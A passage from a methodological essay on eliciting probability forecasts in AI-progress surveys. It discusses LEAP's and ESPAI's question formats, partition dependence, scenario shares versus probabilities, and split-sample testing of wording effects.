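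Because every respondent chooses a different confidence level, the analyst has to convert the answers before comparing them. Suppose A gives a lowest gain of 11 points, a highest of 21, a best guess of 16 and a confidence of 60%. A common conversion stretches each side of the range in proportion to the confidence:

new lower limit = 16 − (16 − 11) × 80/60 = 9.3

new upper limit = 16 + (21 − 16) × 80/60 = 22.7

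This assumes that each additional point of width adds the same amount of probability. In a normal curve, probability thins out away from the centre, so the range has to stretch further. An 80% range extends 1.2816 standard deviations on each side of the median and a 60% range extends 0.8416. If A's best guess is the median and the two tails are equally likely:

new lower limit = 16 − 5 × 1.2816/0.8416 = 8.4

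new upper limit = 16 + 5 × 1.2816/0.8416 = 23.6

A's actual 80% range is 8 to 24, so the normal conversion comes closer. It isn't exact because the original range has a probability of 58% under A's curve, which A rounded to 60%. The gap between the conversions grows as the stated confidence falls. At 40%, the first conversion doubles the width and the normal one multiplies it by about 2.4. Analysts should report which conversion they used when they publish results. The form can reduce the problem by showing respondents the converted range and letting them change it.

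The fourth step is also useful after an ordinary question about quantiles. Suppose B has given 14 and 18 points as the limits of an 80% range. The form could then ask, without mentioning 80%, how likely the gain is to fall between 14 and 18. If B says 60%, the two answers conflict and B should revise one of them. If B keeps the 60%, fitting a normal curve gives an 80% range of about 13 to 19 points and a nearly 5% chance of a gain of at least 20, about nine times the chance implied by the original range.

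### The order of the three numbers

The form above asks for the median last, an order usually chosen to reduce anchoring. An expert who has just written 16 as her median may start from it when looking for a high number and stop too soon, at 18 or 20. Asking for the limits first should make her consider the extremes before she commits to a central estimate.

The evidence for asking for the range before the best estimate is weak. Russo and Schoemaker (1992) found that giving a best estimate first made ranges worse, but Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found the opposite, as did Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999). Block and Harper used printed booklets, so they couldn't be sure participants answered in order. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* compared the two orders in three experiments. Asking for the range first made little difference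 to the accuracy of the best estimate, and the order did not affect the calibration of the ranges.

A designer can therefore choose the order for convenience. Asking for the limits first works well with separate screens and requests for reasons. Asking for the median first suits a form that asks for quartiles, because respondents need the median before they can split each half. A repeated survey should keep the same order in every wave so that readers don't mistake a change of format for a change of opinion.

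### LEAP's question about METR's time horizon

The public also answered LEAP's question about the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median was 3 hours, slightly below the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5. METR's 8 May result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A respondent who gives a 75% quantile for an 80% time horizon has to keep two percentages apart, one for her own uncertainty and one for the model's success rate. It would be clearer to describe the time horizon as "the length of task that the best model completes four times out of five".

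The success rate also changes what people are forecasting. METR does not find the 80% horizon by looking for tasks of exactly the right difficulty. It fits a curve for each model and reads the horizon off that curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 2.1 hours if β is 0.8. The panellists were therefore forecasting β as well as the 50% horizon. In early March, METR had corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, so panellists who remembered older figures may have started from the wrong numbers.

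The 8 May result was already above the public's median, with more than seven months of the year left. An analyst can use such a result to update the rest of a forecast given as quantiles, but not one given only as a median. Suppose an invented panellist has a median of 3.4 hours and quartiles of 2.4 and 4.8. If her forecast is a normal curve when measured in doublings, she gave a 43% chance to a year-end record of 3.1 hours or less, which the new result rules out. Scaling the remaining 57% up to 100% without changing its shape moves her median to about 4.5 hours. She would probably go higher still, since such an early result is also a reason to expect faster progress.

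The institute's summary of the time-horizon answers gives only the medians. Results from LEAP's first three waves suggest how much such medians can leave out. Across the questions that let panellists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert's answer was 18%. The middle half of experts had medians between 9% and 30%, which measures disagreement. The medians of all the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28%, which indicates how unsure individuals typically were. The two ranges are similar by coincidence, and neither is a 50% range for the outcome.

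LEAP's panellists had underestimated a benchmark before. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader noted in a comment below the institute's report that the set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% was about three problems. The median was too low, but whether the experts were also overprecise depends on how many had put their 75% quantile below 33%. Even if many did, a single surprise that affects the whole panel at once is little evidence about calibration.

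A respondent can allow for rapid growth and still forecast too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses its author's forecast of METR's 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, made when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and the author chose a median of 24 hours and a 20% quantile of about 15. Even the 20% quantile was about 1.6 doublings above the record, compared with 1.2 for the median LEAP expert, whose forecast covered a shorter period and a different success rate. The author soon concluded that the forecast had been too low.

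The year-end figure for LEAP's question will also depend on which models METR tests and when it publishes the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results may appear some time after a model's release and that METR may skip some releases. A model released in December might have no published horizon until February. The question therefore has to specify whether "by the end of 2026" refers to the release of the model or the publication of the result. Otherwise two respondents with the same view of AI progress could give different high numbers because one expects METR to publish late.

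## Spreading probability over ranges and scenarios

People are less overprecise when they judge a range that someone else has proposed than when they have to produce their own. The range format applies this to a whole forecast. The survey lists ranges that together cover every possible outcome, and the respondent divides 100% among them:

> By how many points will the highest ECI score rise between 1 November 2026 and 1 November 2027? Please divide 100% among the six ranges below, according to how likely you think each one is.

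| Gain in points | Invented respondent A | Invented respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 4% | 0% |
| 5 to under 10 | 13% | 0% |
| 10 to under 15 | 27% | 26% |
| 15 to under 20 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 to under 25 | 19% | 0% |
| 25 or more | 7% | 0% |

Respondents don't need to understand quantiles, and their answers cannot contradict one another as long as they add up to 100%. The invented respondent C, who overlooked the words "at least" in the fixed-threshold question and divided 100% among the gains, would have answered this question correctly. The format handles very small probabilities poorly, since B's 0.5% chance of a gain of 20 points or more disappears when B answers in whole percentages.

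Economists have used the range format for decades. Since 1968, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, has asked forecasters how likely inflation is to fall within each of several ranges. The European Central Bank started a similar survey in 1999, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked consumers such questions since 2013.

### From ranges to a curve

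Adding up A's answers from the top of the table gives 4%, 17%, 44%, 74% and 93%, which are five points on A's cumulative distribution. As in the fixed-threshold format, joining these points with straight lines works well for A but makes B's 80% range far too wide.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, use a better method for people like B. If a forecaster puts all the probability in two neighbouring ranges, they fit a symmetrical triangle that covers the whole of the likelier range and part of the other. For B, the triangle has to reach from some point L up to 20 and leave 26% of its area below 15:

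2 × ((15 − L) / (20 − L))² = 0.26

This gives L = 12.2. The triangle has a median of 16.1 points and an 80% range of 13.9 to 18.3, very close to B's real forecast. It also assigns zero probability to a gain of more than 20 points, so a planner who cares about that outcome still needs a separate question about it.

Engelberg and his co-authors compared these curves with the single figures that the same economists had given for growth and inflation. Those figures tended to be more optimistic than the middle of the economists' own distributions. AI researchers' best guesses may also tend to fall above or below the middle of their distributions, and a survey can detect this by asking for both a best guess and probabilities for a set of ranges.

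### Evidence for the format

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, ran three experiments comparing the range format with ordinary requests for a 90% range. In one, people forecast temperatures. When they gave 90% ranges directly, the ranges contained the actual temperature about 30% of the time. When they divided 100% among a list of temperatures and the researchers calculated 90% ranges from their answers, the figure was about 74%, still well short of 90%. People who had used the range format first were also less overprecise when they later had to produce a range themselves, so one practice question in this format could help in a survey that mostly asks for quantiles.

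Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay Understanding of Probability Distributions*, compared graphical entry with direct questions. Participants watched a series of numbers flash on a screen, then predicted what a new set from the same source would look like. Some answered questions about statistics such as the average and quantiles. Others built a bar chart by placing 100 markers in columns, and the researchers calculated the same statistics from the chart. The charts gave more accurate results, both for individuals and for the group.

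These participants had just seen a large sample of what they were forecasting. An AI researcher has only a few years of ECI scores, and next year may not resemble them. The experiment therefore shows that a chart works better than direct answers for reporting a distribution people already know, but it is little evidence about how well people can form one. The reporting result is still a good reason to use a chart in a survey. Respondents can see at once that they have left a gap in the middle or put more weight on large gains than they intended. The chart needs enough markers to show small differences. With only 20, each is worth 5%, so A's 4% and 7% would both become 5%.

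### How the list of ranges changes the answers

Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people's probabilities lean towards an even split across the outcomes listed on the form. They suggest that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. As a result, an outcome gets more total probability if the designer splits it into more pieces, an effect called partition dependence.

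A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every answer is 70% belief and 30% an even split:

stated probability = 0.7 × belief + 0.3 × (ranges covering the outcome / ranges in the list)

One form offers three ranges: under 10 points, 10 to 20, and 20 or more. Another splits the top range into 20 to 25, 25 to 30, and 30 or more. A gain of at least 20 points covers one of the three ranges on the first form and three of the five on the second.

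| Chance of a gain of 20 or more | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 26% | 0.5% |
| Stated on the form with three ranges | 28% | 10% |
| Stated on the form with five ranges | 36% | 18% |

Partition dependence distorts small probabilities the most. A's answer moves by 8 percentage points for no good reason, but the change in B's answer is more worrying. On the second form, A's answer is only twice B's, although their beliefs differ by a factor of about fifty. Given what B believes, a safeguard against such a gain is worth its cost only if it prevents a loss about 190 times as large. Given the 18% that B reports, a loss five and a half times the cost is enough.

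The 30% in this model is an assumption. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2011) asked Indian boat owners to forecast the value of their catch using several versions of a form, and the results hardly depended on the version. Boat owners know well from their work how much catches vary. AI researchers have much less experience of how much the ECI varies from year to year, so the version of the form may affect their answers more.

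A survey can measure the bias in its own sample by giving each form to a random half. If the average answers are 28.3% and 36.3%, the difference of 8 points comes from raising the even-split share from one-third to three-fifths, or 26.7 points. Dividing 8 by 26.7 gives a weight of 0.3, and removing it recovers the belief:

(28.3 − 0.3 × 33.3) / 0.7 = 26%

This works for the average but not for individuals, who may differ greatly in how far they lean towards an even split.

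Partition dependence may also partly explain why the format reduces overprecision. On the original form with six ranges, the same 30% pull would stretch B's 80% range from 14–18 points to about 10–20. This would happen to improve the forecast if B was overconfident, but it would obscure what B knew if B had good grounds for a narrow range. Partition dependence is probably not the whole explanation, because Haran and colleagues found the format's advantage with both wide and narrow ranges.

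### Lessons from inflation surveys

When outcomes move away from the ranges on a survey form, different forecasts can produce nearly identical answers. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, the highest range for inflation from 2014 was 4% or more. After inflation rose sharply in 2021, a forecaster who expected 5% inflation the following year and one who expected 8% could both put nearly all their probability in that range.

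The Bundesbank's survey of German households had the same problem. *Households’ Probabilistic Inflation Expectations in High-Inflation Regimes* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2023) reports that people moved considerable probability into the open-ended top range as inflation rose. Averages calculated from the ranges then drifted away from the single figures that households gave elsewhere in the survey. A list of ranges with more detail at high rates of inflation brought the two closer together. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations* (2023), Becker, Duersch and Eife randomly assigned people different lists of ranges. The list affected both how much inflation people seemed to expect and how uncertain they seemed.

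The ECI question could run into the same trouble if progress sped up. A designer can reduce the risk with a few rules:

1. Put a boundary at any value that matters for a decision. If a safeguard pays for itself at a gain of 20 points, 20 must be a boundary, so that nobody has to guess how much of a range lies above it.
2. Check what an even split would imply. On the form with six ranges, a respondent who has no idea and gives each range the same probability has a median of 15 points, close to the recent trend of 14. A list that ran up to 60 points in steps of 5 would give the same respondent a median of about 30.
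3. Keep the ranges equally wide, except for open-ended ones, and narrow enough for confident respondents. An online form can split any range that receives more than half of someone's probability and ask again.
4. State which range each boundary belongs to. "10 to 15" and "15 to 20" both include a gain of exactly 15.
5. Set the ends so that few people need them. If pilot respondents put more than about 5% in an open-ended range on average, add another range beyond it.
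6. Keep the list fixed in a repeated survey. When it has to change, give the old list to half the sample for one more round.

A puts 7% on a gain of 25 points or more, which is slightly more than the fifth rule allows. The analyst doesn't know where in that open range the 7% belongs. Placing it all at 27.5 points gives A's forecast a standard deviation of 6.2 points, which is about right, but placing it all at 35 gives 7.3. One follow-up question solves most of the problem: "If the gain is 25 points or more, what number is it as likely to be above as below?" A would answer about 27.

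### Scenarios in place of numbers

Some questions about AI have no agreed scale, so survey designers have to describe the outcomes in words. In its first wave, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with the impact of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Panellists divided 100% probability among six levels. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in spring 2026, when experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

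This is the range format with verbal ranges, and the same model of partition dependence applies. An even split across six levels would put 33% on levels 9 and 10 together, so the stated 35% would be almost unbiased. The stated 11% for level 10 alone would correspond to a belief of about 9%.

The answers are direct statements of what people believe, but nobody can settle which were right. Murphy and colleagues told the panel that the question is inherently subjective and will never have an official outcome, and they offered prizes for thoughtful written reasons instead of accuracy.

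### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

Another question in the same wave did have an official outcome, and it led to a dispute about what the answers meant. The question described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it that way. A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as reliably as a human professional and at no greater cost.

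| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Quick improvements to existing technology, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
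| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than people | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

On the form, respondents forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made, rather than how likely each scenario was. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask the panel to make that choice in December 2030 and compare the result with the forecasts. On average, experts forecast that 28% would choose slow progress and 23% rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate.

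In the first version of their report, from November 2025, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

#### Why a share is not a probability

Suppose respondent D is 60% sure that moderate progress will be the best description. D also expects 95% of panellists to choose whichever scenario comes closest to the truth, and 2.5% to choose each of the others. D should therefore assign a 60% probability to 95% of panellists choosing "moderate" and a 40% probability to 2.5% choosing it.

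If D reports the most likely share, the answer is 95%. If D reports the average of the two possible shares, it is:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 58%

Both are reasonable readings of the question, and the form's scoring rule determines which would earn D a higher score. Only the second resembles D's belief, because the first would be the same whether D were 51% or 99% sure.

The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* illustrates this with a question that asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a forecaster's answer is not their probability of an eruption. A forecaster who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer about 100%, and one who thinks it is slightly less likely than not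 should answer about 0%.

Even if every panellist reported an average, the result would match their beliefs only if they expected the panel to be nearly unanimous. Let p be the respondent's belief in a scenario, h the share of the panel that would choose it if it were the best match, and m the share that would choose it if it were not:

average share = p × h + (1 − p) × m

p = (average share − m) / (h − m)

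| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share that experts forecast | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Implied belief if 95% would choose the best match | 28% | 50% | 22% |
| Implied belief if 70% would choose the best match | 24% | 62% | 15% |

(The remaining panellists split evenly between the other two scenarios, and the last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) A divided panel is quite plausible, because each scenario combines software, novels and robots, and progress could easily be moderate in one area and rapid in another. In that case, an expert who forecasts that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is only 15% likely.

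Nobody knows which of these calculations panellists made, if any. Many probably just reported their own probabilities, which answers a simpler question and the one most readers cared about. One forecaster who took part later described a third reading, in which the question was about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes.

#### The defence and the correction

One of the report's co-authors replied to the post and defended the format, arguing that asking about a future panel gives the question an outcome, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts, and that a crowd's judgement tends to be better than one person's. The co-author also defended presenting the results as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they referred to the best match among three scenarios. The report had omitted this qualification, and the co-author promised to add it.

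The critic set out the problem with shares in more detail on 20 November. By 2 December, the institute had changed the report and its announcement of the results. According to the corrected text, the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

To its credit, the institute corrected the text within weeks, and the question was only one of 18 in the report. But the correction can't fix the answers already given, because it is still unclear which question each panellist thought they were answering. The 23% is best read as a rough sign that experts on average consider rapid progress possible but less likely than not.

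#### A demanding lowest scenario

The same critic's original complaint, unrelated to shares, was that the slow scenario was too demanding to be the lowest option. AI in that scenario can write songs as good as a major label's and plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. The critic called this nearly AGI, or AGI outright. The critic later added to the post that forecasters on the site Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, after the date of the scenario.

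Murphy and colleagues evidently saw the scenario very differently, since the first version of their report describes it as progress levelling off close to the current level, with few improvements. Much of this dispute was therefore about what AI could do in 2025, although the survey question did not cover that.

The co-author replied that "best match" covers anything slower and that the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities. A fuller set of scenarios would have made a long form longer, and other questions, such as the one with Silver's scale, covered a wider range of outcomes. The team had tried versions that described current capabilities but worried that the extra reading would make answers worse.

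These are fair reasons for having few scenarios, but not for choosing these three. The slow scenario works like an open-ended bottom range. A panellist who expected AI to stagnate and one who expected it to take over half of all short software jobs would both choose it, so a planner cannot learn from its 28% how likely stagnation is. Another reader of the post suggested fixing this by defining slow progress as no significant improvement since 2025 and asking separately what AI could already do.

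Adding such an option below the existing three would probably also shift the other answers. If each answer is 30% an even split across the options and 70% the respondent's actual belief, someone who believes there is a 28% chance of slow progress or less would report 30% when one of three options covers that range and 35% when two of four do. The change is modest, but this calculation leaves out the anchoring that the critic was worried about.

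### Asking about scenarios more clearly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios in a later survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026 and reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked respondents for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
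| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

All of these figures for rapid progress are below LEAP's 23%, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the sample. The calculation with a divided panel suggests that asking for shares could have inflated LEAP's figure, but it also implies that LEAP's experts gave slow progress a probability of only 24%, far below the later answers. Karger and colleagues also surveyed different people, several months afterwards.

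A probability that the panel will choose a scenario is much closer to a respondent's own belief than a share is, although the two can still differ. Someone who thinks rapid progress 15% likely, and expects the panel to recognise it nine times out of ten but to see it wrongly one time in twenty, should answer:

0.15 × 90% + 0.85 × 5% = about 18%

Two short questions would give the survey both a belief to publish and a forecast to score:

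> 1. Which description will best match what AI can do at the end of 2030? Divide 100% among the four descriptions according to how likely you think each is.
>
> 2. In December 2030 we will ask the panel to choose the best match. Which description will the most panellists choose? Divide 100% among the four descriptions again. Your answers may differ from your answers to question 1 if you think the panel could be wrong.

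The second question also includes a warning that it differs from the first. Many respondents will give identical answers to both, which does no harm.

Questions about shares make sense when the aim is to forecast disagreement. In its second wave, LEAP listed possible weaknesses of AI systems and asked what percentage of expert panellists would agree, by the end of 2030, that each was a serious limitation. This percentage is a quantity, like the gain in the ECI, so a single number does not fully forecast it. An answer of 40% could come from someone who is sure that the panel will be divided, or from someone who expects either near-unanimous agreement or almost none. Asking for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the share would distinguish these two respondents.

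## Testing whether wording changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of LEAP's scenarios only after a critic pointed out the confusion between shares and probabilities. Two tests can catch such problems before a survey goes out. Think-aloud interviews are good for finding out what people misunderstand. A pilot respondent fills in the form while explaining how she understands each question and arrives at her answers. Split-sample tests are good for measuring how much a misunderstanding changes the results. Random halves of the sample answer different versions of a question, and if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause.

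### Think-aloud interviews

AI Impacts asked test respondents to take ESPAI while explaining aloud how they understood and answered the questions, according to Katja Grace's *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025). For the 2023 survey, it tested its new questions on AI researchers and students.

A few interviews are enough to find the common misunderstandings. If a share q of people misread a question, the chance that at least one of n pilot respondents does so is:

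1 − (1 − q)^n

Ten interviews have an 89% chance of turning up a mistake that one person in five makes, but only a 40% chance if one person in twenty makes it.

In a pilot of the ECI question, the interviewer could ask respondents to explain in their own words what the high number means, which models count, and how they chose their middle number. A respondent who enters 180 has probably given the final score instead of the gain, and a clearer label would fix that. A respondent who says her high number is "the most I can imagine" needs a better explanation of the 1 in 10 chance.

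Respondents can still make mistakes in the final survey. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 196 of the 2,778 participants, about 7%, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the date moved further away. Some entered a calendar year, such as 2033, where the form asked for a number of years. An online form can catch both mistakes, but misunderstandings are harder to detect. When the survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, or half as much of some other input, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect they misunderstood the question. A form cannot simply reject 0%, since a respondent might mean it, but an interviewer can ask why they chose it.

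### How many people a split-sample test needs

For a difference of δ percentage points between the mean probabilities on two versions, and a standard deviation of σ points among the answers to each, the number of people needed per version is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the usual 95% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

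ESPAI's results provide rough estimates of σ. In 2022 and 2023, answers about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment had standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points. Answers about HLMI vary more. The middle 70% of the probabilities that Adamczewski lists for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%, which implies a standard deviation of about 34 points if the answers were normally distributed.

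| Standard deviation of the answers | People per version to detect 10 points | People per version to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 22 points | 76 | 304 |
| 26 points | 106 | 425 |
| 34 points | 181 | 726 |

So detecting a 10-point difference takes about 100 people per version on the extinction questions and nearly 200 on HLMI. A survey of 100 people, split in two, can reliably detect only differences of about 12 to 19 points or more. If it finds no difference, the wording may still matter a good deal.

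A large survey can be informative even when it finds no difference between wordings. In 2023, half of the ESPAI respondents who were asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example, about bias in AI systems. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.08, so the extra example had at most a small effect.

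Split samples can also reveal contradictions that no single respondent makes. One version of the extinction question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems causes the same outcome. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. But in 2022 the mean answers were 15.7% for the broad question and 20.5% for the narrow one. With about 150 people per version, the difference could have been chance. In 2023, with 1,321 and 661 people, the means were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap of 2.7 standard errors. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for such small differences, but the narrow question should not have the higher mean.

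Comparing two formats is harder when one collects probabilities and the other collects dates or sizes. Averaging the dates doesn't work, because a few respondents write "never", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. It is better to compare the formats at a point they share. For the ECI, half the sample could give the probability of a gain of at least 15 points, and the other half could give the low, middle and high numbers for the gain. If the format makes no difference, the share answering 50% or more on the first form should match the share giving a middle number of 15 or more on the second. The invented respondents A and B would count towards the share on either form, because their probabilities are 56% and 74% and their middle numbers are both 16. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two shares near 50% requires about 390 people per form.

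### Asking for dates or for probabilities

ESPAI's most striking split-sample result comes from comparing two formats for milestone questions. The survey randomly assigned each participant to the fixed-years or fixed-probabilities format and used that format throughout to avoid confusion. The HLMI question had 1,714 usable answers, about 850 per format.

In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Joining these points with straight lines makes them comparable with the fixed-years medians:

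| Years from the survey | Probability of HLMI, fixed-years format | Probability of HLMI, fixed-probabilities format |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not asked | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% |
| 50 | not asked | 90% |

The conflict at 20 years doesn't depend on the straight lines. At least half of the people who gave dates thought HLMI had at least an even chance of arriving within 20 years. At least half of the people who gave probabilities put that chance at 30% or less. Both statements could be true of the same population only if exactly half of it held each view.

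The fixed-years answers put HLMI about twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities answers did, at 10 years instead of 5 for a 10% chance and 40 instead of 20 for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues got the same ratio after fitting curves to everyone's answers. The 50% date was 34 years away in the fixed-years format and 17 in the fixed-probabilities format. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, and larger than the 11 years separating respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates from everyone else.

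The effect also appears in forecasts other than HLMI. Adamczewski looked at when AI would be able to do a retail salesperson's job. Among people who gave dates, 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. If the group that gave probabilities had held the same views, its median probability for 2043 should have been well above 50%, but it was exactly 50%. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years format produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

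### Why the dates come out sooner

Adamczewski and Grace et al. document this effect but don't test what causes it. Still, the raw answers make some explanations less likely than others.

One possible explanation is that people avoid extreme answers. On a probability scale this would pull answers towards the middle, so it could explain why the fixed-years answer for 40 years was 50% and not the 77% implied by the other format. But it would also raise low probabilities, and the fixed-years answer for 10 years was 10%, lower than the implied 23%. Many respondents were also willing to use the ends of the scale. More than a quarter of those asked gave a 100% chance that AI would be able to replace retail salespeople within 50 years. People who give dates might avoid very large numbers, which would bring the 90% date closer, but this can't explain why they put the 10% date at 5 years instead of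 10.

The numbers on the form may also act as anchors, in more than one way. The dates 10, 20 and 40 years divide the future into four periods, so partition dependence, the tendency to split probability evenly across the options shown, would pull answers towards 25%, 50% and 75%. These are nearly the same as the forecasts from the fixed-probabilities format. If those forecasts reflected what people believed, this pull would hardly have changed their answers, so it does not explain why the answers were lower.

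A different kind of anchoring fits the results better. People asked for a date may start from today and move forward until the probability seems right. People asked for a probability may start from 0%, since HLMI doesn't exist yet, and move up. If both groups stop too soon, the first group's dates will be too early and the second group's probabilities too low. This matches the direction of the difference at every point in the table. It would also mean that the best estimate of respondents' beliefs lies between the answers from the two formats.

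The fixed-probabilities format also assumes that the probability will eventually reach 90%. A respondent who sees a one in four chance that HLMI will never be feasible has no date to give for 90%. Some of these respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", but others may have felt obliged to name a year.

Variations on the form could separate these explanations:

1. Give one group the dates 5, 10 and 20 years and another 20, 40 and 80. If the list acts as an anchor, the two groups will give different probabilities for 20 years.
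2. Ask for the most distant date, or the highest probability, first. If people start from the present and stop too soon, reversing the order should produce later dates in one format and higher probabilities in the other, which would narrow the gap.
3. Before asking for dates, ask for the probability that the milestone will ever be feasible. If the 90% dates then move later, or many more people answer "never", the original question was pushing people to name a date.

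The first comparison needs about 180 people per group to detect a 10-point difference, so a survey as large as the 2023 ESPAI could run several such comparisons at once. None of them would show which format is more accurate, because that requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

### All tasks or all occupations

ESPAI also asks about human-level performance in two ways. One part of the sample forecasts HLMI, which covers all tasks, and another forecasts FAOL, which covers all occupations. The table's dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the December 2024 survey come from Portfolio.

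| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Since 2022, the gap between forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has narrowed in absolute years, but not as a ratio. In 2023, the forecasts were 93 years for FAOL and 24 for HLMI, a ratio of 3.9. In 2024, they were 74 and 18 years, a ratio of 4.1.

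These results are odd because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. The definition of FAOL even sounds slightly easier to meet, since it requires only that suitable machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues note that the relationship between tasks and occupations is open to debate. A respondent might think that a job involves more than the tasks on its list, such as deciding which of them to do. According to Portfolio, the survey team still couldn't explain the gap in the 2024 round, though they thought that differences in definitions and questions might contribute.

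The two questions differ in several other respects:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Told to assume no major disruption to science | Yes | No |
| Questions about single occupations first | No | Yes, five |
| Dates in the fixed-years format | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years |
| Told to think of feasibility, not adoption | Yes | Yes, but some may have overlooked it |

The missing instruction about disruption probably explains little. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability within 20 years was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL. If respondents regarded the two as the same event and their answers differed only because of possible disruption, they would have to believe there is a 65% chance that war, regulation or some other disruption to science prevents it within 20 years (1 − 12.3/34.7). With the medians, 30% and 2%, the figure would be 93%. Few AI researchers can be that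 pessimistic.

The different dates come from a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept them for consistency. They can't be the main cause of the gap either, because it also appears among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and never saw those dates. Their median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast that too. Many named jobs in computing and mathematics, the sciences or healthcare. Someone who has just given a date for one of the last occupations can hardly give an earlier one for all occupations. Respondents forecasting HLMI had no such prompt, and some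 may have taken "every task" to mean typical tasks. If so, the FAOL answers would be better considered.

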